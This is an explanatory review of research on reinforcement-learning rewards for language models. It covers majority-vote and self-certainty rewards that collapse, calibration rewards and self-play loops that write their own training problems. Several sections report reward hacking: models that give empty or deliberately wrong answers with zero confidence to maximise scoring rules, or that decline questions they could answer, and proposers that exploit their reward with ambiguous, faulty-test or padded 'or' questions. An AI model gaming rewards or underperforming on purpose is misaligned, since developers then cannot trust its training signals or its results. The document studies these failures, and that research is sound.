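Simulations with λ at 0.1 and an initial confidence of 62% gave a threshold of about 536 problems. Above it, the voting reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every problem ended up with the same answer. The simulated threshold depends on the choice of λ, so its closeness to the one for Qwen3 is a coincidence.

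Ding then tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. It received six digits and had to output whether the first three added up to more than the last three. One version ran the network a second time with the two halves swapped and subtracted the result, which cancels any bias shared by all inputs. This version never collapsed in 168 runs. When Ding added a strong shared bias back in, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. The shared bias therefore causes the collapse, at least in this network.

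The theory was less successful at predicting which networks would collapse. Simulations based on measurements of each network before training were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. One network that was predicted to be almost completely safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test any pretrained language models, so the strength of the shared direction in a model like Qwen3 remains unknown.

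Ding also tried adding a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch. In the simplified model, a large enough bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In all 24 Transformer runs with a bonus weight of one half or more, it also stopped the network from giving every problem the same answer. But accuracy still fell to about chance, because the network's confident, balanced answers were unrelated to the sums. The bonus blocked one shared direction, but many others can move a whole group of problems while keeping the answers balanced, and training followed one of those instead.

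### When certainty rewards remain useful

These rewards suit test-time training because it usually involves few problems. He et al. trained a model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, a school mathematics competition, without the answers. Both the voting reward and true accuracy rose and then levelled off. The model also improved on AIME 2024, a harder competition not used in training.

They then chose 32 training problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, every label in training was wrong. The model still improved on both competitions and didn't collapse. Wrong labels alone therefore don't cause collapse when there are so few of them.

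Another experiment trained the model, one problem at a time, on six problems for which its most certain response was usually wrong. Its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. These were the same two it had learned to answer correctly when trained on them directly, so its most certain responses to them were already mostly right. The result shows that sharpening can carry over from one problem to another, but two favourable cases can't show how often it helps.

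Training on a small set of problems doesn't always prevent collapse either. Jin and colleagues trained a model directly on the 279 problems of a LiveCodeBench test. It degraded more slowly than on the large training set, but the length of its answers still collapsed at around step 70, and training with self-certainty as the reward reduced its accuracy from 16% to 10%. The safe number of problems probably varies with the model, the task and the reward.

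He and colleagues use the timing of the collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary training on correct answers. They define the *model collapse step* as the point in majority-vote training at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that the correct answers would give. A model that collapses later has a stronger initial link between confidence and correctness, so it should also gain more from ordinary training. Across seven models, later collapse did go with larger gains. With settings chosen to speed up failure, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven on correct answers.

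The training in this test needs no correct answers, but the paper's definition of collapse compares the rewards with them. A developer without correct answers would therefore need another way to detect collapse, although the paper says the test needs none.

### Random rewards can also raise scores

A higher test score does not prove that a reward contained useful information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards go to right and wrong answers equally often, so one would expect their effects to cancel out on average.

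The gain from random rewards largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations:

- GRPO's limit on each update may amplify habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code.
- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.
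- Stronger models may benefit for some other reason, since the effect of GRPO's limit looks too small to carry a signal and some models outside the Qwen family improved too.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. It also argues that the problems used for this training do not overlap with the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. The model could still have seen the test problems, which is the more serious concern.

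*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, with and without an instruction to solve a maths problem. Training had a different effect when the instruction was included, even though there was no problem to solve. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour the model already has, and some of the random updates then reinforce it.

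Given these results, Qwen's MATH500 scores alone are weaker evidence that a certainty reward works. Zhao and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing self-certainty with random rewards. In their set-up, random rewards caused a collapse, while self-certainty gave steady improvement and also helped Llama and OLMo models. Self-certainty therefore seems to carry some information of its own, at least early in training.

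### Changing the vote

Most proposed remedies are meant to make the majority label more reliable. In Co-Reward (He et al., 2025), the model answers both the original question and a rephrased version, and an answer earns one point for each version whose majority answer it matches. If the model misreads "12 boxes of 6 pens" but understands "6 pens in each of 12 boxes", the two majorities will differ and the wrong answer will earn one point instead of two.

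Rephrasing a question cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes under both wordings. It is also unlikely to prevent the kind of collapse that Ding describes, because a model that answers 0 to everything gives the same answer to every version of a question and so receives full reward.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that majority voting discards the distribution of votes. A split of 33 to 31 produces the same label as 64 to 0. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) weight the votes by the model's confidence in each reasoning step and hold separate votes in subgroups of attempts, so that one early majority does not dominate. They report relative improvements of 13.1% on AIME 2025, which would raise a score of 20% to 22.6%, and 8.1% on AMC. But the weights come from the same model as the votes, so they may favour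 the same mistakes.

A program can also give no reward when the evidence conflicts. The self-trained judge of Liang and colleagues does this when its current votes and past labels cancel out exactly, but even a slight preference produces a label with full reward. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* suggests minimising the use of answers with a moderate share of the votes, since those cause the most false rewards.

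None of these changes gives the model outside information. *When Self-Belief Misleads* proposes obtaining correct answers for selected training problems and using the model's own labels for the rest. This costs less than obtaining correct answers for every problem, and it can correct a confident mistake that a vote among the model's own answers would have confirmed.

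## How can a model be rewarded for stating its confidence truthfully?

A certainty reward rises when a model becomes surer of its answer, whether or not the answer is right. A developer who has the correct answers can instead ask the model to state its confidence in each answer and reward it for being calibrated. When a calibrated model states 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. Formulas that reward honest probabilities are decades old, but if used carelessly, they give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose.

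### Why rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing is the best policy, because a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right and "I don't know" always earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually has the same flaw.

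This reward also does not depend on the model's stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but when asked for its confidence afterwards, the model nearly always gave a figure above 90%. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers. After training, the error was 0.37 on HotpotQA, and the average across six other datasets had risen from 0.40 to 0.46.

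One remedy is to penalise wrong answers. In the scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold stated in the question. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so guessing makes sense only for a model that is more than 90% sure. (For t = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

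Developers can train on similar rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing accuracy, particularly in larger models. But a single threshold teaches a model only whether its confidence in an answer is above or below it. When Damani and colleagues gave half a point for abstaining, calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.31. They add that a model may stop practising hard questions if it learns to decline them.

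### Rewards that favour honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule is a payment for stated probabilities that is highest on average when the stated probability is the true one. The best-known example is the Brier score, from 1950. As a reward, it is

−(q − a)²

where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true probability of being right is p, the average reward works out as

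−(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The first term is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of −0.21 for stating 70%, −0.25 for 50% and −0.30 for 100%.

Many natural-looking rewards do not encourage truthful confidence. For example, a network trained to maximise EAGER's confidence-weighted bonus would always state full confidence, because wrong answers carry no penalty.

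The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It penalizes misplaced certainty much more severely than the Brier score does. For a wrong answer at 99.9% confidence, the penalty is 6.9 under the logarithmic score and just under 1 under the Brier score. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

A model can game the reward through the second term of the Brier average, p(1 − p). It cannot change this term by stating a different confidence, but it can by giving a different answer. The term is zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and an answer that is certain to be wrong is easy to write. A model that writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated and earns the maximum reward.

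After training a model for correctness, Damani and colleagues continued training it on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. In its main experiments, models trained on the Brier or logarithmic score alone answered at most 0.03% of questions correctly.

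One way to avoid reinforcing deliberately wrong answers is to train only the model's stated confidence, not its answers. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer trivia questions, then treated each answer as fixed text and used the logarithmic score to train the confidence that followed. The calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. On medical exam questions, which were not part of the training, the error fell from 0.448 to 0.115, but it did not improve on a test of common sense.

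The drawback is that the model doesn't get any better at answering. A developer who also wants accuracy has to train for it separately or combine the two rewards.

### How large the correctness reward must be

Damani and colleagues added 1 for a correct answer to the Brier score. Whether this removes the incentive to fail depends on the relative sizes of the two parts. Suppose the Brier penalty has weight k. A model that states its confidence honestly then earns an average of

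p − kp(1 − p)

while a deliberate wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The table compares two weights, and also the logarithmic score with weight 1 plus the same correctness reward.

| Chance of being right | Brier, k = 1 | Brier, k = 2 | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

With k at 1, the average reward is p², so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more on average. With k at 2, a model that has a 30% chance of being right earns more on average by failing on purpose, and the break-even point is a 50% chance. Under the logarithmic version, the break-even point is about 65%.

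The general condition comes from comparing right and wrong answers given with the same confidence. Let S(q, 1) be the scoring penalty for a right answer and S(q, 0) the penalty for a wrong one. At low confidence, a right answer has the larger penalty, because it makes the stated doubt look misplaced. The correctness reward λ has to cover the difference:

λ ≥ S(q, 1) − S(q, 0) for every q

For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2q, which is at most 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is just enough. But for the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no fixed reward is enough.

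Training with the combined reward gave similar accuracy to training on correctness alone, but with lower calibration error. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 62.1% instead of 63.0%, and calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.37. On mathematics, accuracy was almost the same, and the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

A model could achieve a low calibration error by stating its average accuracy every time, so Damani and colleagues also measured how often a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one. On HotpotQA this was 69%, compared with 50%, or chance, for the model trained on correctness. On unfamiliar datasets the calibration error was 0.21, less than half that of the correctness-trained model but still substantial. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

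### Which rewards cannot be hacked this way

Tan and colleagues generalise this condition to rewards in which the value of a correct answer can itself depend on the stated confidence. Their scheme has two functions, f(c) for a right answer given with confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one. They want it to have three properties:

- **Interpretability:** greater confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
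- **Proper scoring:** stating the true probability earns the most on average.
- **Best effort:** an honest model earns more as its chance of being right goes up.

They prove that a scheme has these properties, in a weak form that allows ties, exactly when

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 for every c between 0 and 1

and f(0) ≥ g(0), with the values at zero taken as limits. If the ratio is always below zero, there are no ties and honesty is the only best policy.

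The equality comes from proper scoring: the average reward is p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c), and for it to peak at c = p, its slope there must be zero. The condition at zero comes from best effort. When the model's chance of being right increases slightly, its average reward changes in proportion to f(c) − g(c), so right answers must earn at least as much as wrong ones. Because f rises with confidence and g falls, this gap is smallest at zero confidence, so checking it there is enough. For the Brier scheme with weight k, f(0) is 1 − k and g(0) is 0, which again gives the limit k ≤ 1. A reward for correctness alone also passes the weak test, since it gives the model no reason to fail, but it doesn't encourage the model to state its confidence truthfully.

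The theorem also connects the Brier reward to the abstention thresholds of Kalai and colleagues. Imagine that every question belongs to many quizzes at once, each with its own threshold t and its own weight w(t). Stating a confidence of 0.6 means answering in every quiz with a threshold below 0.6 and abstaining in the rest. The total rewards are

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

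A model that overstates its confidence enters quizzes in which it expects to lose points, and one that understates it misses quizzes in which it expects to gain them. With w(t) = 2(1 − t), the integrals give 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Tan and colleagues prove that every scheme that passes the weak test has this integral form, apart from one constant added for right answers and another added for wrong answers, where the second is no larger than the first.

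The Brier scheme with k at 2 fails the test, although Tan and colleagues describe it as non-hackable for confidences above 25%. Above that level, a slightly better chance of being right earns slightly more reward. But a model with a 40% chance of being right still averages −0.08 for an honest attempt, so it would do better to give up completely. An honest attempt earns more than giving up only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

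### When models exploited the reward

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on three small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and four datasets. They used all four datasets only with Qwen 2.5 (3B). Two datasets contained mathematics problems, the third was HotpotQA, and the fourth was HotpotQA with two passages removed per question. Sometimes the removed passages were irrelevant, but on the hardest questions they were the two that contained the answer, so the model had to rely on what it already knew. The table shows the percentage of these questions that Qwen 2.5 answered correctly after training.

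| Training reward | Both relevant passages present | One present | Neither present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness + Brier, k = 1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness + Brier, k = 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

The results fit the theory. The unhackable reward barely reduced accuracy, and the logarithmic reward, which has a higher break-even point, reduced it more than the doubled Brier penalty did. Under both hackable rewards, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hardest questions. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

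When the evidence for a question is missing, a user may want the model to answer "Unknown". Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should decline such questions or offer a guess labelled as very unlikely, and they describe how to build a reward that deliberately favours declining doubtful questions. The results still count as gaming because the developer wanted the best available answer, and because the model also declined many questions it could have answered from the passages it was given.

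The theory predicted the outcome less well on other datasets. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both hackable rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. A model trained on correctness solved 53% of the easiest third of these problems, so it must have had a better than even chance on some of them. Under the doubled Brier penalty, an honest attempt at those problems should have earned more than giving up. Perhaps giving up was the better choice for most problems early in training, and the model then stopped trying the others.

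The opposite happened on BigMath, an easier set of math problems. On its hardest third, accuracy was 32.3% with the correctness reward, 31.9% with the doubled Brier penalty and 27.5% with the logarithmic reward. On the original HotpotQA, neither hackable reward lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point. Part of the difference may be that giving up earns little extra on problems a model almost always or almost never solves. Tan and colleagues leave the question to future work.

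Damani and colleagues had seen the same inconsistency with the logarithmic reward. In a toy task, a model had to predict the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws, and it could answer −1 to decline. The model trained with the logarithmic reward learned to decline nearly every time and scored 0%, while the model trained with the Brier reward scored 34.4%. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic model still answered 59.5% of questions correctly. Every question in that test came with both relevant passages, so the test would have revealed a general collapse but could have missed a tendency to decline when evidence was lacking.

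A developer can also make the logarithmic reward safe by setting a minimum stated confidence. Tan and colleagues set the minimum at 1/202 and reduced the logarithmic weight to 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. A right answer then earned at least as much as a wrong one at every permitted confidence, and they found no hacking.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem assumes that the program marking the answers is always right. When it isn't, a model earns the most reward by stating the probability that its answer will be marked correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a valid answer can fail an exact-match test because it is missing from the list of accepted answers. If a model has a 90% chance of being correct and the program rejects a tenth of correct answers, the model earns the most by stating 81%.

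Checking that accepts wrong answers is easier to exploit than checking that rejects right ones. Bani-Harouni and colleagues counted a trivia answer as correct if its word-overlap score with the reference was above 0.5. "12 May 1998" would therefore pass for "12 March 1998", because two of the three words match. The scoring rule would reward high confidence in such answers, so a model trained on both accuracy and confidence could learn to give them. Damani and colleagues limited their mathematics training to problems with numerical answers because errors in checking could make training unstable.

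The theory also covers only answers that are entirely right or entirely wrong. A biography with nine true statements and one false one has no useful single probability of being correct. Bani-Harouni and colleagues partly addressed this by training the model to state a separate confidence for each answer to questions that have several. The calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.08, but each answer still had to be either right or wrong.

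Finally, the guarantee describes which policy earns the highest average reward, and training may not find that policy. Standard GRPO also optimizes a slightly different objective, because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Tan and colleagues removed this division because earlier research had found that it biases confidence, and Damani and colleagues removed it too.

Rewards that favour the same honest policy can also differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence and underconfidence. One of the unhackable schemes gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the true probability is 70%, stating 90% lowers the average reward by 0.13, while stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05. The Brier reward falls by 0.04 in both cases. Tan and colleagues found that schemes that penalise overconfidence more heavily generally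 produced less overconfident models. But on the easiest third of DeepMath-103K, the model trained with the logarithmic scheme above solved only 33% of problems, compared with 53% for a model rewarded for correctness alone, although the scheme gives no incentive to fail.

To reduce the risk of collapse, the smallest model, Gemma 4 (E2B), needed a different training algorithm and a bonus of 5 for following the output format. That bonus was five times the maximum reward for a correct answer.

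## What happens when a model also writes the questions it trains on?

EAGER's questions came from a fixed rule, but since 2025 several methods have trained language models to write their own problems as well as solve them. These methods don't need a large stock of human-written problems, but training also changes the questions the model writes, and a question can earn reward without teaching the model anything useful.

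### The proposer and the solver

These methods use a proposer that writes problems and a solver that attempts each one several times. Often a single model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. A program scores the attempts. The solver earns reward for answers the program treats as correct, and the proposer earns reward according to how often the solver succeeded. An algorithm such as GRPO then updates both roles, and the loop repeats.

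Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model only a prompt naming a topic, such as algebra word problems. The same model proposed the questions and solved them, so answers from the proposer would have been just as likely to be wrong as the solver's. The researchers therefore used majority voting to reward the solver. The model's accuracy rose from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. But a comparison run with a reward for format reached 55% on linear equations, so much of that gain may not have depended on majority voting.

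In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) also use majority votes, but they train the proposer and solver in turn, freezing one while the other learns. To discourage repetition, a program groups similarly worded questions in each batch. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), each question then loses reward equal to its group's share of the batch. If 32 of 128 questions are near-copies of one another, each loses 0.25. The program compares only wording, so it could treat the same sum in a different story as a new question.

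In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the proposer writes a small Python program and an input for it. Running the program gives the correct output, which the solver has to predict. In other tasks, the solver has to work out the input or the program instead.

In *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the proposer starts from the answer. It might receive a person's name, search for facts about that person, and write a question whose answer is the name. The solver then has to find the name by searching.

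In the table, p is the share of the solver's attempts that the program counts as correct.

| Method | Source of the correct answer | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Questioning Language Models | Majority vote | 1 if some but not all attempts agree, otherwise 0 |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | 1 − 2\|p − ½\|, minus the repetition penalty |
| Absolute Zero | Running the program | 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1 |
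| Search Self-play | Chosen in advance | 1 − p |

In all four methods, the solver's basic reward is 1 for an answer that counts as correct and 0 otherwise.

### Why flawed questions can look usefully difficult

Questions of medium difficulty waste the least training, because GRPO needs attempts that earn different rewards. If the solver has a 50% chance of success, eight attempts will include both successes and failures 99% of the time. This falls to 57% if the chance of success is 10%, and it falls to 8% if the chance is 1%.

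The proposer's reward in *Absolute Zero* favours hard questions over moderately difficult ones, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The proposer receives 0.5 if the solver succeeds in four of eight attempts and 0.875 if it succeeds only once.

All these formulas infer a question's difficulty from the solver's results, but other properties, such as ambiguity, can produce the same results. Suppose the proposer writes, "A shop sells pens in boxes of 6 at $12 a box. How much do 12 cost?" The answer is $24 if "12" means pens and $144 if it means boxes. A solver with perfect arithmetic might give each answer half the time. The table compares this question with three others, using eight attempts and leaving out the repetition penalty.

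| Question | Solver's answers | Self-Questioning reward | R-Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | All eight agree | 0 | 0 |
| Hard but clear | Four are right, four make different mistakes | 1 | 1 |
| Ambiguous | Four give $24, four give $144 | 1 | 1 |
| Missing the price | Two guesses agree, six differ | 1 | 0.5 |

The proposer gets as much reward for the ambiguous question as for the hard one, and some reward even for the impossible one. The solver then trains on whichever answer got the most votes. As the solver becomes more certain of that answer, the proposer's reward for the question falls, which creates an incentive to find new ambiguities.

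R-Zero also gives the proposer its highest reward when half of the solver's attempts disagree with the answer the program treats as correct. If the proposer finds such questions, the solver trains on labels that only about half of its own votes support. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for disagreement between several versions of the solver, but an ambiguous question could cause that disagreement too.

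Programming problems allow a similar exploit when the proposer writes the tests. Chen and colleagues reward the proposer if the solver's program passes some but not all of five tests. If one test is wrong, a correct program passes four, so even a trivial problem earns the proposer the full reward. The solver earns 0.8 for a correct program and can earn 1 only by reproducing the mistake. Their model still improved from 32% to 39% on a set of competition problems.

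Without a check, a question that nobody can answer would earn the maximum reward in Search Self-play. Lu and colleagues therefore give the solver the documents that the proposer found, mixed with some unrelated ones, and require it to answer without searching. The program discards the question if the solver fails. It also discards questions that contain the answer or that the proposer wrote without searching.

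This check should remove most unanswerable questions, but a question with several right answers can pass. Suppose the question asks for a physicist who studied at Cambridge and won a Nobel Prize, and the proposer's documents mention only one. The solver will probably name that physicist during the check. When it searches freely, it may name another. The program then marks a correct answer as wrong, and the proposer earns reward as a result.

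### How invalid questions cause collapse

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) measured how invalid questions affect training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and predict their output. A filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. They then removed the filter and tried different rewards.

The solver earned reward either for predicting the real output or for agreeing with its other attempts. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, with failure judged against either the real output or the output the proposer claimed. The table shows accuracy after training. Accuracy before training was about 14%.

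| Solver rewarded for | Solver's failures judged against | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | 71% | 0.2% |
| Real output | Claimed output | not reported | 0.6% |
| Agreement | Real output | 67% | 0.2% |
| Agreement | Claimed output | 67% | 0.7% |

With the filter, a solver rewarded only for agreement learned almost as much as one rewarded for correct predictions. Without it, the training pool filled with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or how decimals were displayed, and solvers rewarded for agreement reached nearly full reward with almost no accuracy within about 200 steps.

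In a second experiment, Pu and colleagues replaced Python with a small arithmetic language in which every valid expression has exactly one result. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for real results stayed near their initial accuracy of 53%, but those rewarded for agreement fell to 38% and 18%. Ambiguous programs therefore seem to explain why solvers rewarded for real results collapsed in Python, while the agreement reward can cause a collapse even without ambiguity.

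Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the data matters more than designing the reward, and their results support this for the rewards they tested. But their formula gives the proposer the highest reward when every attempt at a task fails, whereas *Absolute Zero* gives it nothing for such a task. The experiment doesn't show whether giving no reward in that case would have prevented or delayed the collapse.

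They also found that, without the filter, solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed sooner when the program judged failures against the real output instead of the claimed one. They suggest that this led the proposer to write cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers could more easily converge on the same wrong answer. The evidence for this effect is mixed, because in the arithmetic language the same combination ended with 38% accuracy, compared with 18% when claimed outputs were used.

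When the filter admitted 5% of invalid programs, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed, which made the problem hard to notice. Test accuracy was still 65% when the filter admitted 20% of invalid programs, but only 0.4% when it admitted 40%. Even then, an average that included other kinds of task remained slightly above its initial level, so a developer who checked only that average would have missed the collapse.

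Running a program twice also lets some random programs through. One that prints the result of a coin flip gives the same output both times in half of cases. Filtering also cannot supply new problems. Late in training with the strict version, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool and learning stalled. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage mainly to a lack of problems of suitable difficulty.

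### A judge that learns from its own votes

Answers about long documents are harder to check because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a verifier to the loop, with the same model acting as proposer, solver and verifier. The proposer reads some documents and writes a question and a reference answer. The solver answers the question, and the verifier judges eight times whether the two answers mean the same thing.

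The verifier makes eight judgements and earns reward for each one that matches the majority. This is majority voting again, so it can reinforce the verifier's existing errors, such as a tendency to accept vague answers.

The solver's reward is the higher of the verifier's majority verdict and a simple text match. The text match gives 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the solver's response, so a list of years that includes the right one earns full reward even if the verifier rejects it. Taking the higher score protects correct paraphrases from rejection, but it also rewards wrong answers that pass only one of the two checks.

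*SPELL* limits the verifier's drift by training it only on cases where its majority vote agrees with the text match. The text match is independent of the verifier's votes, but it isn't fully reliable. If both the majority and the text match accept the list of years, training will reinforce that mistake. The proposer may also have written a wrong reference answer.

In the training that Yang and colleagues report, the method still raised the average scores of base Qwen2.5 models on six long-document tests. The gains were 13.9 points for the model with 7 billion parameters, 14.4 for the one with 14 billion and 9.1 for the one with 32 billion. The proposer also loses reward if the solver can answer a question without the documents, which discourages questions based on general knowledge.

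### Which outside anchors have helped?

The methods differ in how they anchor their questions and answers to something outside the model. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) compare several of these anchors in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*. Their method, R-Few, shows the proposer up to five human-written examples before it writes a question. The solver also trains on some human examples, and the program selects questions on which the solver succeeds 30% to 70% of the time.

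The table compares R-Few with R-Zero, Absolute Zero, SPICE and General-Reasoner by their average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning, for two sizes of Qwen3. SPICE takes its questions and answers from documents. General-Reasoner trains on about 232,000 examples without self-play.

| Training | Outside anchor | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 41.9 | 49.9 |
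| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Program execution | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | About 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Zero improved both models, but its performance levelled off sooner than R-Few's. The small set of human examples in R-Few helped, although R-Few still labels its generated questions by majority vote. Absolute Zero had the most reliable answers of the self-play methods but the lowest scores, probably because it trained only on programming while the tests covered other subjects. Yu and colleagues took the scores for Absolute Zero and SPICE from another paper, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

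*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter check than running programs on test cases. The proposer writes a formal specification, which states what a program must do for every permitted input. The solver writes a Rust program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a tool called Verus checks the proof. Verus accepts a program only if it meets the specification for every permitted input, including those that a few tests would miss.

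Wilf and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model solved 65.6% of a set of 274 problems with one attempt each. A model trained without new problems solved 34.5%. When they kept the new problems but trained on every solution without checking it, the score was 31.8%, no better than adding no new problems.

Their proposer also had less incentive to exploit the solver, because they did not train it with a reward. Instead, they showed it earlier problems labelled by difficulty and asked for new ones at a chosen level. This controlled difficulty only roughly. The solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36% of attempts at those meant to be hard. Varying the examples shown to the proposer, instead of keeping them fixed, raised the share of unique problems from 29% to 45%.

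Formal verification does not guarantee that the specification describes the intended task. Wilf and colleagues illustrate their method with a sorting program whose specification requires the final list to be in order. If that is the only requirement, a program that deletes everything in the list also passes, because an empty list is in order. The proof would be correct, but the solver would learn nothing about sorting.

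Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolve on Graph*, give the proposer less control over the question. They use a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. A program picks a chain of links, such as from Goodison Park to the team that plays there and then to the team's owner, and runs the matching database query to get the answer. The proposer only has to phrase the chain as a question.

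The query returns every correct answer in the graph, so a solver does not lose reward for naming a correct answer that is missing from the key. If a question has four right answers and the key lists only one, a solver that names all four scores 0.4 on the F1 measure, which combines precision and completeness. The proposer could then earn reward for a question that the solver had answered perfectly.

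To check the wording, the solver has to recover the full set of answers from the facts the proposer retrieved. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method beat the strongest earlier one by an average of 7.5 points on how often the first answer was correct and 12.1 points on F1. But it covers only six query patterns, and any fact missing from the graph is also missing from the answer key.

### When the answers are right but the questions don't help

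The proof checker Lean accepts only valid proofs, which makes it a nearly ideal way to check answers in formal mathematics. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Lean to study whether the proposer still games its reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a related but easier one for it to practise on.

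The proposer's reward for each theorem was 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, but it got no reward for theorems that the solver never proved or that were among the easiest 30% in the batch. When trained with only this reward, the proposer eventually wrote theorems made of many statements joined by "or". Over 80% of its theorems had this form, compared with under 10% of the originals, and their conclusions were almost ten times as long.

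A theorem made of statements joined by "or" is true if any one of them is true. The solver therefore needs to prove only one statement, but it has to find one it can prove in a long and confusing theorem. This search probably made it fail often enough for the theorem to count as usefully hard. Lean checked every proof correctly, but the solver was practising a skill rarely needed to prove the target theorems.

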